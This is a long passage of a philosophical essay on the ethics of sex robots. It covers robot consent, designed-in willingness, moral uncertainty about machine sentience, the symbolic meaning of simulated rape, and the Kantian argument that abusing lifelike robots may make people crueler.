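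Whether a robot could consent raises the issues of free will and consciousness. Many philosophers think that human choices have causes and can still be free if they come from the chooser's own wants and reasons. On this view, the obvious objection to robot consent, that a robot's answer results from its program and circumstances, does not rule it out. Frank and Nyholm expect future robots to perform the functions that people associate with deliberating about a sexual proposal and then accepting or declining it. But a system might perform those functions without being conscious of anything, and on the sentience account, no one would then need its permission.

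Frank and Nyholm suggest that robots able to consent could be desirable because sex to which both human and robot consented could set a good example for sex between people. They note that the other way to avoid setting a bad example is to have no sex with robots at all. A robot that can consent can also refuse, which makes it a strange thing to sell. A customer might never have sex with a robot that could refuse every time, but if the maker prevented that, the robot's agreement would begin to look like a formality.

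Making a robot a legal person gives little reason to think that its consent matters. A lawyer interviewed for The Daily Beast's *What does consent mean when one of you is a robot* observed that corporations, municipalities and ships can all be legal persons. That status lets them hold property or be sued, but nobody thinks a ship can consent to sex or refuse it. Some practical uses of the status don't even require it. Tampere University's *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?* notes that robots could have public registration numbers, as cars do, without a category of electronic persons. Harris and Anthis record that in 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia and Tokyo granted residence to a chatbot. Neither decision was a reason to think that the machine could now be a victim of sexual assault.

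Peeters and Haselager give two reasons why a robot's consent has no legal force today: the robot is not a legal person, and it is not sentient. Parliament could make robots legal persons by passing a law, but that would not make them sentient. Frank and Nyholm's argument works best for robots that join the legal community because they resemble human persons in the ways that make consent important. If robots join it for convenience in insurance or taxation, their membership doesn't show that their consent to sex matters.

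### Is a manufactured yes valid?

Suppose a company builds a robot that is sentient and as thoughtful as an adult human. The company also gives it an intense desire to please its owner, which it can overcome only with great effort. When the owner proposes sex, the robot says yes and means it. It understands the act, and nobody is threatening it. But the company designed the robot to be willing and makes money from that willingness.

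The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended designs of this kind for two decades. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he argues against the view, then the consensus in a very small literature, that using intelligent robots as unpaid labour would be a new form of slavery. He defends in particular designing robots that want to serve. In *Designing People to Serve*, he observes that fiction about robots usually imagines servants so miserable that they revolt, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* A servant that loves its work would not have this misery. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), he extends the argument to sex. He agrees that present models are "just machines", for which nothing is good or bad, but thinks that designing later robots to serve humans sexually may be very good for the robots.

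Danaher, who reconstructed the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, separates it into claims that people could accept or reject one at a time. He is inclined to agree that artificial persons are possible and that people could design them to serve human goals. Whether doing so would be permissible is a separate question. He mentions Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", whose robot leads a rather tragic life because it must obey human commands. Unlike the robots Petersen defends, it has to obey whether it wants to or not.

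A common objection is that if eager robot servants are acceptable, so are humans genetically engineered to be eager servants, which most people find appalling. Petersen replies that few ethical views can easily explain why even the human case is wrong, and he denies that the available explanations apply to robots. Part of the difficulty is that the engineered servant would not otherwise have existed. She is glad to be alive and likes her work, so it is hard to say that her makers left her worse off. But the human case may still be wrong even if it is hard to explain why, and most people are more confident that nobody should breed contented servants than they are in any theory that would permit it.

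*What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) defends the opposite conclusion, that programming agents of human-level intelligence to be obedient servants is unethical, though it concedes that doing so might sometimes be beneficial overall. These claims are consistent if the wrong lies in what the makers do rather than in how the servant's life turns out. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing artificial systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy, meaning their control over their own lives.

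Nobody chooses their first desires, which is a problem for an argument from autonomy. Humans evolved to be interested in sex, and parents shape much of what their children care about, but adults can still give valid consent. So the robot's consent cannot be invalid merely because its desire came from outside.

It seems more troubling that the desire came from someone who meant to exploit it. If a man secretly gives a woman a drug that makes her want him, her consent is sincere but invalid. Petersen's defenders can point out that the man overrode a will she already had, whereas the robot had no earlier will to override. But suppose parents bring up their daughter from birth to want nothing except to please the man they have chosen for her. They didn't override an earlier will either, yet if she agreed as an adult to sleep with him, few people would think her agreement left nothing wrong. The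 strongest reply for Petersen's side is that she had a natural capacity for other interests, which her parents stifled, while a robot has no nature for its maker to stifle. This reply is less persuasive for a robot intelligent enough to have developed other interests if its maker had allowed it to.

A robot's consent would count for something if the robot could examine its desire to please, decide against it and leave without penalty, though its makers might still have acted badly. Asking the robot whether it is happy would not settle the matter, because a manufacturer that had succeeded in building a robot to please would have made sure it said yes.

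Sparrow raises a different doubt in *Robots, rape and representation*. If robots could think and feel as human beings do, he says, doing anything to one without its consent would normally be wrong. But he wonders whether sex would matter to it. Rape is such a grave wrong among people because of the social meaning of sex, its role in human lives and the severe psychological harm most victims suffer, so raping someone who cares little about sex is still rape. But robots will not reproduce or bond sexually, and Sparrow sees no reason to expect them to care about sex. Forcing it on a sentient robot might then be no worse than stealing from it.

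He allows that robots designed as sexual partners might be an exception, because they might care deeply about sex and suffer profoundly if someone raped them. Petersen thinks these same robots might have good lives. But a maker who gave a robot a strong interest in sex, so that it would consent willingly, would also make it much worse for the robot when an owner ignored its refusal.

### How should people act if they are unsure?

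Sparrow wrote in 2017 that people were a long way from knowing how to build a sentient machine, and might never know. More recent statements about language models, which can enable a robot to converse, range from dismissal to serious uncertainty. In April 2025, Kyle Fish, who researches AI welfare at Anthropic, told the New York Times that his personal estimate of the chance that Claude or another current system was conscious was about 15%. A few months later, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that there was no evidence of conscious AI, and urged companies not to build systems that seem conscious. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, described the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. None of these statements rests on a test that could settle the matter.

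One response is to weigh the chance of doing wrong against the cost of holding back. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not estimate anything. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that his robot is sentient and, if it is, a 50% chance that a certain act would distress it. He counts the cost to himself of giving up the act as 1 unit and the harm to a distressed robot as 1,000 units. The expected harm is then:

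0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units

Five is more than one, so he should refrain, although he thinks the robot almost certainly feels nothing. If he put the chance of sentience at 0.01%, the expected harm would be 0.05 units and he could go ahead. He should refrain if the chance is above 0.2%.

This method is fragile because nobody knows how to tell a 1% chance of sentience from a 0.01% chance, and the owner's answer depends on which he picks. A large enough harm can also outweigh any doubt. If he raised the harm to a million units, he would have to hold back even if the machine had only a three in a million chance of being sentient, and he might have to extend the same concern to a thermostat. Bryson would add that the calculation leaves out what other people lose through misplaced concern for machines. Petersen's robots raise a further problem, because a sentient robot that wanted sex would lose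 something if its owner abstained.

Some people would object to any such calculation. A man who is unsure whether a sleeping woman agreed to sex earlier in the evening should leave her alone rather than work out the odds, because the act requires her consent and he may not trade that against his pleasure. But he knows that she is someone whose consent he needs, while the robot's owner is unsure whether the robot is someone at all. A rule against every act with any chance of wronging somebody would forbid ordinary acts such as mowing the lawn. Some rough judgement of how likely and how serious a mistake would be therefore seems unavoidable.

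Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in August 2025, when it gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end some conversations in its consumer chat products. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, limited the measure to extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour. The models were to end a chat only as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when a user asked them to, but not when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status, and was looking for inexpensive ways to reduce risks to their welfare in case they did.

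The company also reported that in tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown an aversion to harmful tasks and apparent distress when users persisted with them. This is weak evidence of feeling, because Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful content and would expect the same behaviour from a model that felt nothing. The case for letting Claude end conversations relies much more on how little it inconveniences users. They can start another conversation immediately, so even a very small chance of sparing the model distress might justify the inconvenience.

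## Can the act be wrong because of what it represents?

If a robot certainly felt nothing, abusing it could not wrong the robot, but the abuse might still be wrong because of what it represents. A crowd that hangs an effigy of a politician destroys only straw, yet the politician has good reason to take offence. People who object to simulated rape often do so for a similar reason. They think a man who enjoys it shows contempt for women, even if no woman ever hears about it.

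### When does an act with a robot represent rape?

In *Robots, rape and representation*, Sparrow starts from the view that sex is something a person has with someone else. A robot without sentience is not someone, so a man who uses one is, strictly speaking, masturbating. But his act also represents something, as a picture does. Sparrow imagines a robot that can request, accept or refuse sex. If its user continues after a refusal, it backs away, protests and struggles. The user is then acting out a rape, although he is not committing one. Sparrow acknowledges that most real rapes look different, and chose this stereotype because it makes the clearest case.

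A person can simulate raping a robot even if nobody can actually rape one, just as an actor can represent a killing with a rubber dagger that cannot kill. Sparrow calls it "more than a little disingenuous" to deny this when the robot explicitly protests. Sparrow argues that because the robot cannot be a victim of rape, the scene can only refer to the rape of a woman.

A user might also say that he isn't thinking of women, because he desires robots as robots. Sparrow answers that the meaning of an action, like that of a word, depends on a community. A guest who raises his glass and says "cheers" can't make it an insult by privately deciding that it is one. Sparrow offers two accounts of how a community settles what an act means. On what might be called the majority account, an act means what most people would take it to mean if they saw it or heard about it. On the idealised account, it means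 what a typical member of the community would conclude if she knew all the facts and applied the community's conventions carefully.

The two accounts agree about the robot that refuses. Most people who heard about the scene would recognise it as a rape scene. Sparrow thinks a fully informed observer, who would know about the user's unusual tastes, would still take the robot to stand for a woman, because there is a limit to how private the meaning of an act can be. He allows that this might change if more than a small minority of people desired robots as robots.

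### Silent robots and sex toys

The accounts give different answers about a robot that neither agrees nor refuses. Sparrow argues that, on the idealised account, using it for sex represents rape, because the robot stands for a woman, rape is sex without consent and the scene contains no consent. The woman it stands for might be drugged or unconscious. On the majority account, the act probably does not represent rape. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and the UK do not conclude that somebody is unwilling when they see a sexual scene in which nobody explicitly consents.

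Sex toys cast doubt on the idealised account. A toy doesn't consent either, but nobody accuses its owner of rape. The obvious explanation is that a robot represents a whole woman, while a toy represents nobody. Sparrow points out that this is debatable, because a toy shaped like a body part might represent a person. He also recognises that the reasoning would apply to sexual fantasies, since people seldom imagine a partner explicitly agreeing.

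The idealised observer may be misreading the scene. A portrait of a man's head and shoulders does not represent a man without legs, because viewers who know the conventions of portraits fill in what the painter leaves out. An observer who knew the conventions of sexual scenes equally well would not treat every silence as a refusal, so she would agree with the majority about silent robots and would have no complaint against the owners of toys. Sparrow worries that people who assume a silent robot is willing may be assuming that women are always available, an assumption he regards as a central part of the culture that excuses rape. If he is right, the fault lies in a habit of interpretation that is much older than robots.

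Two colleagues suggested to Sparrow that a robot's silence should count as refusal only when the robot could have imitated consent, which would separate sophisticated robots from dolls and toys. Sparrow rejects the suggestion, partly because witnesses would have to examine a robot's processor to know what they had seen, and partly because a maker could escape criticism by leaving the words of consent out of the robot's vocabulary. Mulert's definition of imitated non-consent nevertheless relies on a similar test. It still covers a talking robot whose maker left out "yes", but a maker could escape criticism by leaving out speech altogether.

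### From a bad message to a bad character

Novelists and film directors also represent rape, and many people admire them for it, so representing rape with a robot is not wrong merely because it represents rape. Sparrow thinks that representing it for pleasure expresses disrespect for women. He argues that simulated rape endorses real rape even if it causes none, just as an advertisement promotes its product even if nobody buys more of it.

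Defenders deny that such simulations endorse anything. Some appeal to a "magic circle" around games and fictions, inside which ordinary moral judgements do not apply, so that a poker player who bluffs is not a liar. Sparrow has some sympathy for this, since art and literature would be hazardous if every thought they prompted committed the reader to a belief about the real world. But he doubts that it excuses everything in a game or fiction. People condemn those who enjoy racist caricatures, and he sees no good reason to treat sexist ones differently.

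The content of a representation does not show what its user thinks of the real thing, so a critic needs some other way to connect them. One possible connection is that simulated rape makes real rape more likely. Sparrow finds that plausible but accepts that many people do not, and he concludes that without it the criticism has to be about character. He turns to virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges conduct by asking what sort of person would do it. On this view, character includes what a person tends to feel and enjoy as well as what he does. Someone who is delighted by a colleague's illness has a fault, even if he sends flowers. Similarly, Sparrow argues, a man who regularly takes pleasure in simulated rape shows himself to be sexist, intemperate and cruel, whether or not he would ever attack anyone. Trying it once would show much less, because character appears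 only over time.

This explains why the wrong does not depend on effects, but it relies heavily on inferring a vice from the enjoyment of a representation. Sparrow notes that the philosopher Stephen Kershnar rejects that inference. Many gentle people enjoy reading about murders. To distinguish them from the robot's user, Sparrow needs to say that they enjoy the puzzle or the suspense, while the user enjoys the violation itself. That may often be true, but describing what the user did is not enough to establish it.

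### Cruelty to robots and kindness to them

The same argument covers abuse that is not sexual. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot to show how well it keeps its balance. About 20 million people have watched it, and many commented that they felt sorry for the robot or that the kick was cruel. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) adds three imaginary cases. In the first, a man beats a lifelike robot dog in a rage until it stops working. In the second, a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black, and speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it.

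Like Lancaster, Sparrow thinks that such an act is wrong even if you never find out. He adds that it cannot be wrong simply because it upsets you, since it is hard to see why you should be so upset unless it were already wrong. The butlers are perhaps his most convincing case, because nothing except racism seems to explain why the man treats them differently. The man in the video kicks Spot to demonstrate its balance, and he may have felt nothing towards it. Although the two men's blows might look alike, only the butlers' owner gives us reason to think badly of him.

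Sparrow thinks that kindness to a robot does not show a real virtue, even if cruelty to one can show a real vice. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it gently, and he finds nothing to admire in this. Audiences at his talks often agreed, but he had not tested how many people share his view.

He offers two explanations. The first is that people are generally slower to credit virtue than to condemn vice, especially when an act was bound to fail. An incompetent attempt at murder is still nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes us wonder how much the person wanted to help. The second is that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which for Aristotle includes knowing what makes a life go well and how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness, but vice requires no such wisdom.

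Sparrow allows exceptions. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot dog for a real one may be showing real kindness. Someone who winces when a person kicks a robot dog may be too, because her concern is for dogs.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes Sparrow's claim that cruelty to robots can show vice although kindness to them cannot show virtue. He argues that vice needs practical knowledge too, since a person who sets out to damage a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. Sparrow could answer that this is a skill, like a burglar's knowledge of locks, and not wisdom. But Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder has a bigger problem. A failed poisoner believed that his victim would die, whereas a man who beats a robot normally knows that it feels nothing, so he is not attempting cruelty. He is more like a child who executes her dolls. If kindness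 to a robot has no merit because the person knows what robots are, the same knowledge should make cruelty to it less blameworthy.

Affection for a representation is not always foolish, either. A widow who kisses her husband's photograph knows that it is paper, and she is expressing love for him. Sparrow finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, and perhaps it usually doesn't. But the widow's kiss shows that someone can direct a good feeling through an object at what it represents, just as the butlers' owner directs a bad one. The asymmetry therefore looks more like a difference between typical cases than a rule about virtue and vice.

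### Prostitution and the partner who always says yes

Some critics object even to sex robots that never imitate refusal. Kathleen Richardson, writing in Technology and Society, starts from a parallel with prostitution. She stresses that she did not invent the parallel, since David Levy and the inventor Hugh Loebner had jointly proposed robots as alternatives to human sex workers, and Levy expected owners to enjoy them much as clients enjoy prostitutes. In Richardson's view, a man who buys sex treats a person as an object and ignores what she feels. One buyer she quotes compared it to using a public lavatory. People often ask Richardson why she cares, since robots are only things. She agrees that they are, but replies that if a practice is unethical among human beings, it is unethical to extend it to machines.

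As a general principle this is too strong. Many households once forced slaves to wash their clothes, but nobody thinks this makes it wrong to use a washing machine. The households wronged people, and the machine is not a person. If prostitution is wrong because the buyer ignores a woman's feelings, a robot has none for him to ignore. Richardson's best answer is that a sex robot looks like a woman, whereas a washing machine does not look like a laundress. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, interprets her this way, taking her to think that sex robots represent approval of the transaction between buyer and prostitute by copying it. The argument still depends on the premise that such transactions are generally wrong, which people who defend sex work deny.

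Sinziana Gutiu's complaint is about consent and does not depend on prostitution. In *The roboticization of consent* (2016), she criticises makers for giving female robots stereotyped looks and manners. In an earlier paper, which Danaher quotes, she called the sex robot "an ever-consenting sexual partner". Its user never has to ask, listen or compromise. She thinks he learns that "only no means no", meaning that a woman has agreed unless she objects.

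Gutiu also says that these robots let men act out rape fantasies, which can be true even if the robots always consent. On any one evening the robot may represent a woman who happens to be willing, but over several years it represents a woman who is never unwilling, and perhaps one who is unable to refuse. Since a real woman's "yes" counts as consent only if she could have said no, the robot's guaranteed "yes" may represent something less than consent. Sparrow shares the concern, and contrasts the robot with pornography, which represents a woman as always willing only while someone is watching it.

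The complaint is weaker against a user who imagines only an evening with a willing partner. A love song in which the beloved always says yes does not represent her as unable to say no. Masturbation involves no listening or compromise either, and few people object to it for that reason. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher suggested that a robot is different because its user has bodily contact with something that looks and acts somewhat like a human being, but he added that he did not know what to make of the difference. It does make the robot a better likeness of a person, but a likeness of a willing partner does not obviously insult anyone.

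### Can the meaning change?

Danaher thinks that Richardson, Gutiu and many other critics use an argument with a common structure:

1. Sex robots represent ethically problematic sexual norms.
2. If they do, developing or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So developing or using them will have bad consequences, and we should probably do something about it.

Danaher points out that the call to do something does not strictly follow from the premises, but he is more interested in the premises themselves. He largely accepts that many sex robots represent bad norms. A robot cannot consent, but he notes that it still gives outward signs of willingness or refusal, and that its user responds to them in ways that follow or break the standards people should observe with one another. A symbol also needs someone to interpret it and some basis for the interpretation. Here the basis is the robot's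 resemblance to a woman and the intentions of the people who make and use it.

But Danaher argues that this symbolism is contingent in two ways. Makers could remove it, for example by building robots that look more like ordinary women and clearly signal agreement beforehand. Societies could also reform it, because the meaning of a practice varies with culture. He takes several examples from Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who discuss objections to markets. Many philosophers think that a man who paid his wife for sex would corrupt their marriage, but among the Merina of Madagascar, husbands are expected to pay as a sign of respect. Among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, relatives honoured the dead by eating them, and some caught a fatal brain disease as a result, which gave the Fore strong moral reasons to find another way of showing respect.

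Danaher concludes that everything depends on consequences. If sex robots did more good than harm, people would have reason to change what they take the robots to mean. He thinks nobody yet knows the consequences, so he recommends introducing the robots gradually, as a monitored social experiment. He had taken a stronger position in a 2014 article, where he compared a man who enjoys simulated rape to someone who laughs at a racist joke and treated the enjoyment as bad in itself.

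The retreat goes too far. A man who raises his middle finger at a neighbour insults her, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that the gesture might have been a friendly greeting if history had gone differently. Likewise, before the Fore changed their customs, someone who refused to take part may have shown disrespect as his neighbours understood it, even though the custom was dangerous. A society's reason to change a meaning does not entitle one person to act as if it had already changed. Makers also cannot easily remove the symbolism from a robot that they sell for simulating rape, because customers are paying for that symbolism. Danaher's reply is therefore a much stronger defence of ordinary sex robots than of abusive uses.

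### Why does role-play between adults seem different?

Mulert imagines a user who lives and dies alone on a desert island with a robot built for simulated rape. He can't affect anyone else, yet many people would still think he was doing wrong. To explain why, she draws on the philosopher John Tillson's principle that simulating a wrong is itself a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations may outweigh it. Tillson holds that the simulation is wrong because it disrespects the people who suffer the real thing, whatever its effects. By this principle, the islander disrespects women, children and survivors of sexual violence.

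If the islander's act is wrong because of what it simulates, it should also be wrong for adults to act out a rape together by agreement, a practice known as consensual non-consent. In both cases everyone capable of consenting has consented, but many people find consensual non-consent much less troubling. In an American campus survey of 1,440 students that Mulert cites, 10% said they had tried some form of it.

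Zerat Games relied on this comparison in 2025. In March it released No Mercy, a video game that simulated rape and incest, on a global gaming platform. After a public outcry and bans in Australia, Canada and the UK, the company asked in an open letter whether people who act out such scenes with a partner at home should go to prison as rapists. It also said that people should do what they want during sex "as long as they don't harm anyone".

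Mulert answers that the two simulations have the same content but different settings. Before a scene, careful partners discuss what they want, what they will not do and how to interpret a "no" said as part of the performance. They agree on a safe word that stops everything, and they look after each other afterwards. They act out a violation of one partner's authority over her own body, but their arrangement depends on respecting that authority. If one partner ignores the safe word, the act becomes a real assault. Mulert argues that such a setting can cancel the disrespect the simulation would otherwise express. She calls this "contextual negation by moral opposition".

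She tests a simulation by asking which wrong it is about and whether its setting affirms the value that wrong violates. An anti-bullying workshop where students act out verbal abuse passes, because it exists to promote kindness. Her defence of role-play covers only good practice. Partners sometimes misunderstand what they have agreed to, and abusers can use role-play as a cover. The campus survey also found that students who had tried it were more likely to have suffered recent violence from a partner, so some may have felt pressured to take part.

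Mulert argues that a lone user fails the test because there is nobody else whose wishes he could respect. Programming the robot to negotiate first would not help, since he would only be simulating respect. A reviewer asked her why simulated rape should express real disrespect if simulated negotiation cannot express real respect. She replied that a person can show disrespect alone, but respect requires someone to recognise. A man who burns a gay pride flag in his bedroom disrespects gay people, but if he raises one there he does not respect them in a comparable way.

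The example does not quite prove this. A man who stands alone in his kitchen in silence for two minutes on Armistice Day surely shows respect for the dead. Mulert's point holds only for respect that consists in deferring to another person's decision. A user who stops when the robot says stop has not deferred to anyone.

The couple's negotiation is supposed to cancel the disrespect, but it is also unclear who is being disrespected. Mulert describes a couple, Lilly and Max, who follow all the rules but have Lilly play a real woman whose rape was in the news. She thinks this is wrong, because respecting Lilly does nothing for the woman she plays. But on Tillson's principle every simulated rape disrespects real victims, and none of them takes part in the negotiations. Mulert would say that an ordinary scene concerns sexual autonomy in general, which the couple affirm. She also considers two men,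 one of whom pretends to be a woman. Their setting may cancel the disrespect if the scene is about human autonomy, but not if it is about women's autonomy. She doesn't decide which it is about, so her verdict depends on how broadly one describes the wrong.

### Fantasy, fiction and acting

A person who fantasises about rape has no partner to negotiate with. If a fantasy is a simulation, it seems to be wrong by Mulert's argument, just as the islander's act is. That would be a severe judgement on many people. She cites studies estimating that up to 70% of people in Belgium and Canada have fantasies connected with bondage, domination or pain, though not necessarily with rape. A reviewer also suggested that someone who wants the fantasy but not the reality has, in a sense, negotiated with himself. Mulert doubts that such a person can meaningfully say no to himself and leaves the question for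 further research.

She could exempt fantasies because the fantasist only thinks and doesn't act. But on the desert island, it is hard to see why using a machine would disrespect women more than imagining the same scene. Using the machine may still be better evidence of character. A man who spends his savings on it and uses it every week is probably more attached to the idea than one who occasionally fantasizes about it.

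Fiction suggests that context can oppose a wrong without negotiation. A novelist may write a rape scene from the rapist's point of view, alone at her desk, and use the rest of the book to show what he has done to his victim. Mulert sets depictions aside because she is concerned with people who carry out a simulation themselves, but actors do that too. Suppose an actor has been cast as a rapist in a play that condemns the character, and he practises his movements at home with a dummy. He is as alone as the islander, but he does nothing wrong. Now suppose two actors carefully agree on every movement in a film that treats rape as a joke. They respect each other, but their consent does not make the film less contemptuous. A second participant's consent is therefore neither necessary nor always enough to cancel the message.

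The actor's purpose excuses him, but purpose alone cannot explain why role-play seems better than using the robot, because the couple want sexual pleasure too. The difference may be that a decent partner's pleasure depends on the other person being really willing. If Max discovered halfway through that Lilly was frightened and wanted to stop, he would be horrified, which would show that he had been enjoying a game with her and not her violation. On this view, role-play gives evidence about what the couple enjoy, while using a robot does not, because the robot can never be really unwilling. But the robot's user may be just like Max, and the lack of evidence does not show that he enjoys the wrong thing.

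According to Mulert, the philosopher Garry Young distinguishes people who enjoy a simulation as a simulation, perhaps for the thrill of a taboo, from people who enjoy it as a substitute for something they really want to do. Young thinks the first group may do nothing immoral as far as the representation is concerned, whether they use role-play, a game or a robot. Mulert agrees that substitution is worse but says the act is disrespectful whatever the motive. The actor with his dummy is a reason to doubt her claim, since his purpose seems to remove the disrespect entirely.

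### Murder in video games

The gamer's dilemma, which Morgan Luck named in 2009, is also a challenge for Tillson's principle. Most people think it is acceptable to commit murder in a video game but not child sexual abuse. Neither virtual act harms a real person, and both real crimes are terrible. So people must either find a morally relevant difference between the virtual acts or change their minds about one of them. Tillson's principle does not by itself distinguish the two, because virtual murder also simulates a wrong that has real victims.

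One plausible difference is what players enjoy. In a typical shooting game, they enjoy aiming, surviving and winning, and the designers could replace the human enemies with aliens without spoiling the game. Replacing the child in a game of sexual abuse would spoil the player's enjoyment. This also explains why some virtual killing seems objectionable. Most onlookers feel uneasy when a player ignores the contest, seeks out helpless characters and prolongs their suffering.

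Social meaning may be another difference. In 2014 Danaher followed Stephanie Patridge, who argues that some images are so closely tied to the real mistreatment of a group that a player cannot decide for himself what they mean. Ordinary virtual murder doesn't single out a group, but a game about lynching would, and many people who happily play shooting games would refuse to play it. No Mercy is open to the same objection because its subject was sexual violence against women. A player who did not enjoy that subject would also have had little reason to choose the game.

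Sparrow suspects a double standard, since most societies criticise representations of sexual violence far more readily than representations of other violence. If so, people could resolve part of the dilemma by becoming stricter about violent games, and the same would apply to violence against robots. If a man beats a humanlike robot because he enjoys imagining its terror, the fact that his act isn't sexual doesn't make it better than simulating rape. A boxer who hits the same robot to improve his footwork is doing something quite different.

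### What can defenders of sexual liberty say?

Defenders of sexual liberty can object to Sparrow's claim that the community decides what an act means. Two generations ago, most people in Britain would have said that sex between men expressed contempt for decency and the family. If the majority decides, then it did express contempt, whatever the two men felt for each other. Yet the men were right to ignore the majority's interpretation. If public interpretation could make a private act wrong, any sexual minority's private acts could become wrong because neighbours misunderstood them.

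People who defend acting out rape fantasies with a robot can argue that critics hold sexual imagination to a standard they apply nowhere else. People enjoy revenge tragedies without wanting revenge, and someone aroused by an imagined rape may be appalled by a real one. A robot may be the most considerate way to act out such a fantasy, because role-play with a person risks pressure and misunderstanding, as Mulert acknowledges, while using a robot puts no partner at risk. Yet she holds that role-play can be permissible and that using the robot never is. A man who followed her advice would have to give up the fantasy or involve another person in it.

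Those who dislike the available robots can also ask for different ones. Some feminists objected to pornography that they thought degraded women, and responded by making their own. Danaher's *Building better sex robots* recommends the same approach to bad sex robots as an alternative to bans.

The comparison with sex between men shows that a hostile public interpretation is not enough to make an act wrong. The comparison is less useful when the user interprets the act the same way. A robot that imitates refusal appeals to him because it represents a woman refusing, so his neighbours are right about what the scene represents, though they may be wrong about what he enjoys in it. One user might be sickened by the thought of doing the same to a woman, while another would like to do it and is held back only by fear of prison. The second has the vice that Sparrow describes, even if he never touches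 anyone. The first may have nothing worse than a strange taste, but a woman considering sex with him could reasonably want to know which kind of user he was if she learned of it.

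## Does abusing robots make people treat others worse?

A woman considering sex with such a user might also want to know whether the robot had changed him. Even if he began with nothing worse than a strange taste, a year of ignoring a machine's protests might make him care less about a person's. If so, the act would endanger people, whatever it revealed about his character at the start. Kicking a robot or swearing at it could have a similar effect. Immanuel Kant had the same kind of worry about people who mistreat dogs.

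### From Kant's dog to Darling's robots

Kant held that only beings who can govern themselves by reason matter for their own sake. He accepted that animals feel, but he thought they lacked this ability, so people had no duties to them. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. Kant said the man damages the humane feeling that he owes to other people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". The duty to spare the dog is therefore an indirect duty, owed to human beings.

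Few philosophers now accept Kant's view that cruelty to a dog is wrong only because of what it does to people, but he could still be right that cruelty to animals makes people crueler to each other. His reasoning may suit robots better than dogs if robots have no moral status. Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots at MIT, applied it to them in 2016. She argued that if people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, the point "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions". She had in mind social robots, which makers design to engage people's feelings. People may have to suppress sympathy to hit a robot that whimpers and backs away, but not to hit a factory arm.

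Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, states the argument as follows:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat human beings badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat human beings badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot looks and behaves like something that can feel. Treating it badly means doing something to it that would be wrong if it had moral status. Premise 2 is a moral claim, which Flattery assumes as a duty that other reasons can outweigh. Premise 1 is empirical and depends on three psychological claims. The first is that the robot's behaviour triggers the user's moral reactions, such as reluctance to continue when something cries out. The second is that repeatedly overriding this reluctance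 weakens it. The third is that the same reluctance restrains the user with people. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails.

### Objections to the argument

David Levy, who defends sex robots, objects that animals can suffer and robots cannot. Flattery replies that the dog's suffering was never Kant's reason for sparing it. The danger comes from seeing what looks like pain and carrying on regardless, which people can also do with a robot.

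The philosopher Paula Sweeney's objection is harder to answer. People believe a dog yelps because it is in pain, but they do not believe this of a robot. A man who smashes robots may therefore only be getting used to smashing things he knows cannot feel, which need not affect how he treats people. Flattery answers that moral reactions depend much less on such beliefs than Sweeney supposes. In workshops that Darling ran, for instance, people who had played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes all refused to destroy them, although they knew the toys felt nothing.

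This supports the claim that lifelike robots trigger moral reactions. It doesn't show that overriding a reaction weakens it, or that any weakening affects how someone treats people. Surgeons overcome a strong reluctance to cut into a living body, and nobody expects this to make them violent outside work. They have learnt when the reluctance is out of place, and a robot's owner might learn the same about whimpering machines. Kant's defenders can reply that a surgeon cuts for the patient's good, which preserves her sympathy, while a man who beats a robot for fun has no such purpose. That may be right, but it is another guess about psychology. The people in Darling's workshops may also differ from the people who worry the critics, since someone who enjoys a robot's protests may have had little reluctance to begin with.

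Flattery considers another objection, drawn from Sparrow's work, that simulated rape can encourage real rape only if it represents real rape, so a user who never thinks of women runs no risk. He replies that the user might represent a woman unknowingly, or might react to the robot's behaviour without representing anyone, and that his habits could change in either case. One can therefore argue from the act's effects without settling what it means.

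Other critics, such as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, object that the argument protects robots only for the sake of human beings. But the argument is meant for people who think robots have no moral status, and on their view it neglects no robot's interests.

Someone could also accept premise 2 but worry that it rules out too much. Heavy drinking makes people more likely to treat others badly, and so may stressful jobs such as policing, yet few people would forbid them all. *Flattery* concedes that a risk to others is one consideration among several. How much that risk counts against abusing a robot depends on how large it is, which philosophers cannot work out by reasoning alone.

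### Why build the robots at all?

Flattery defends the argument against these critics and raises a difficulty of his own. Darling and others use the argument to support legal protection for lifelike robots. But if such robots endanger people by inviting abuse, the obvious remedy is to build fewer of them, rather than fill homes with them and then pass laws to manage the danger.

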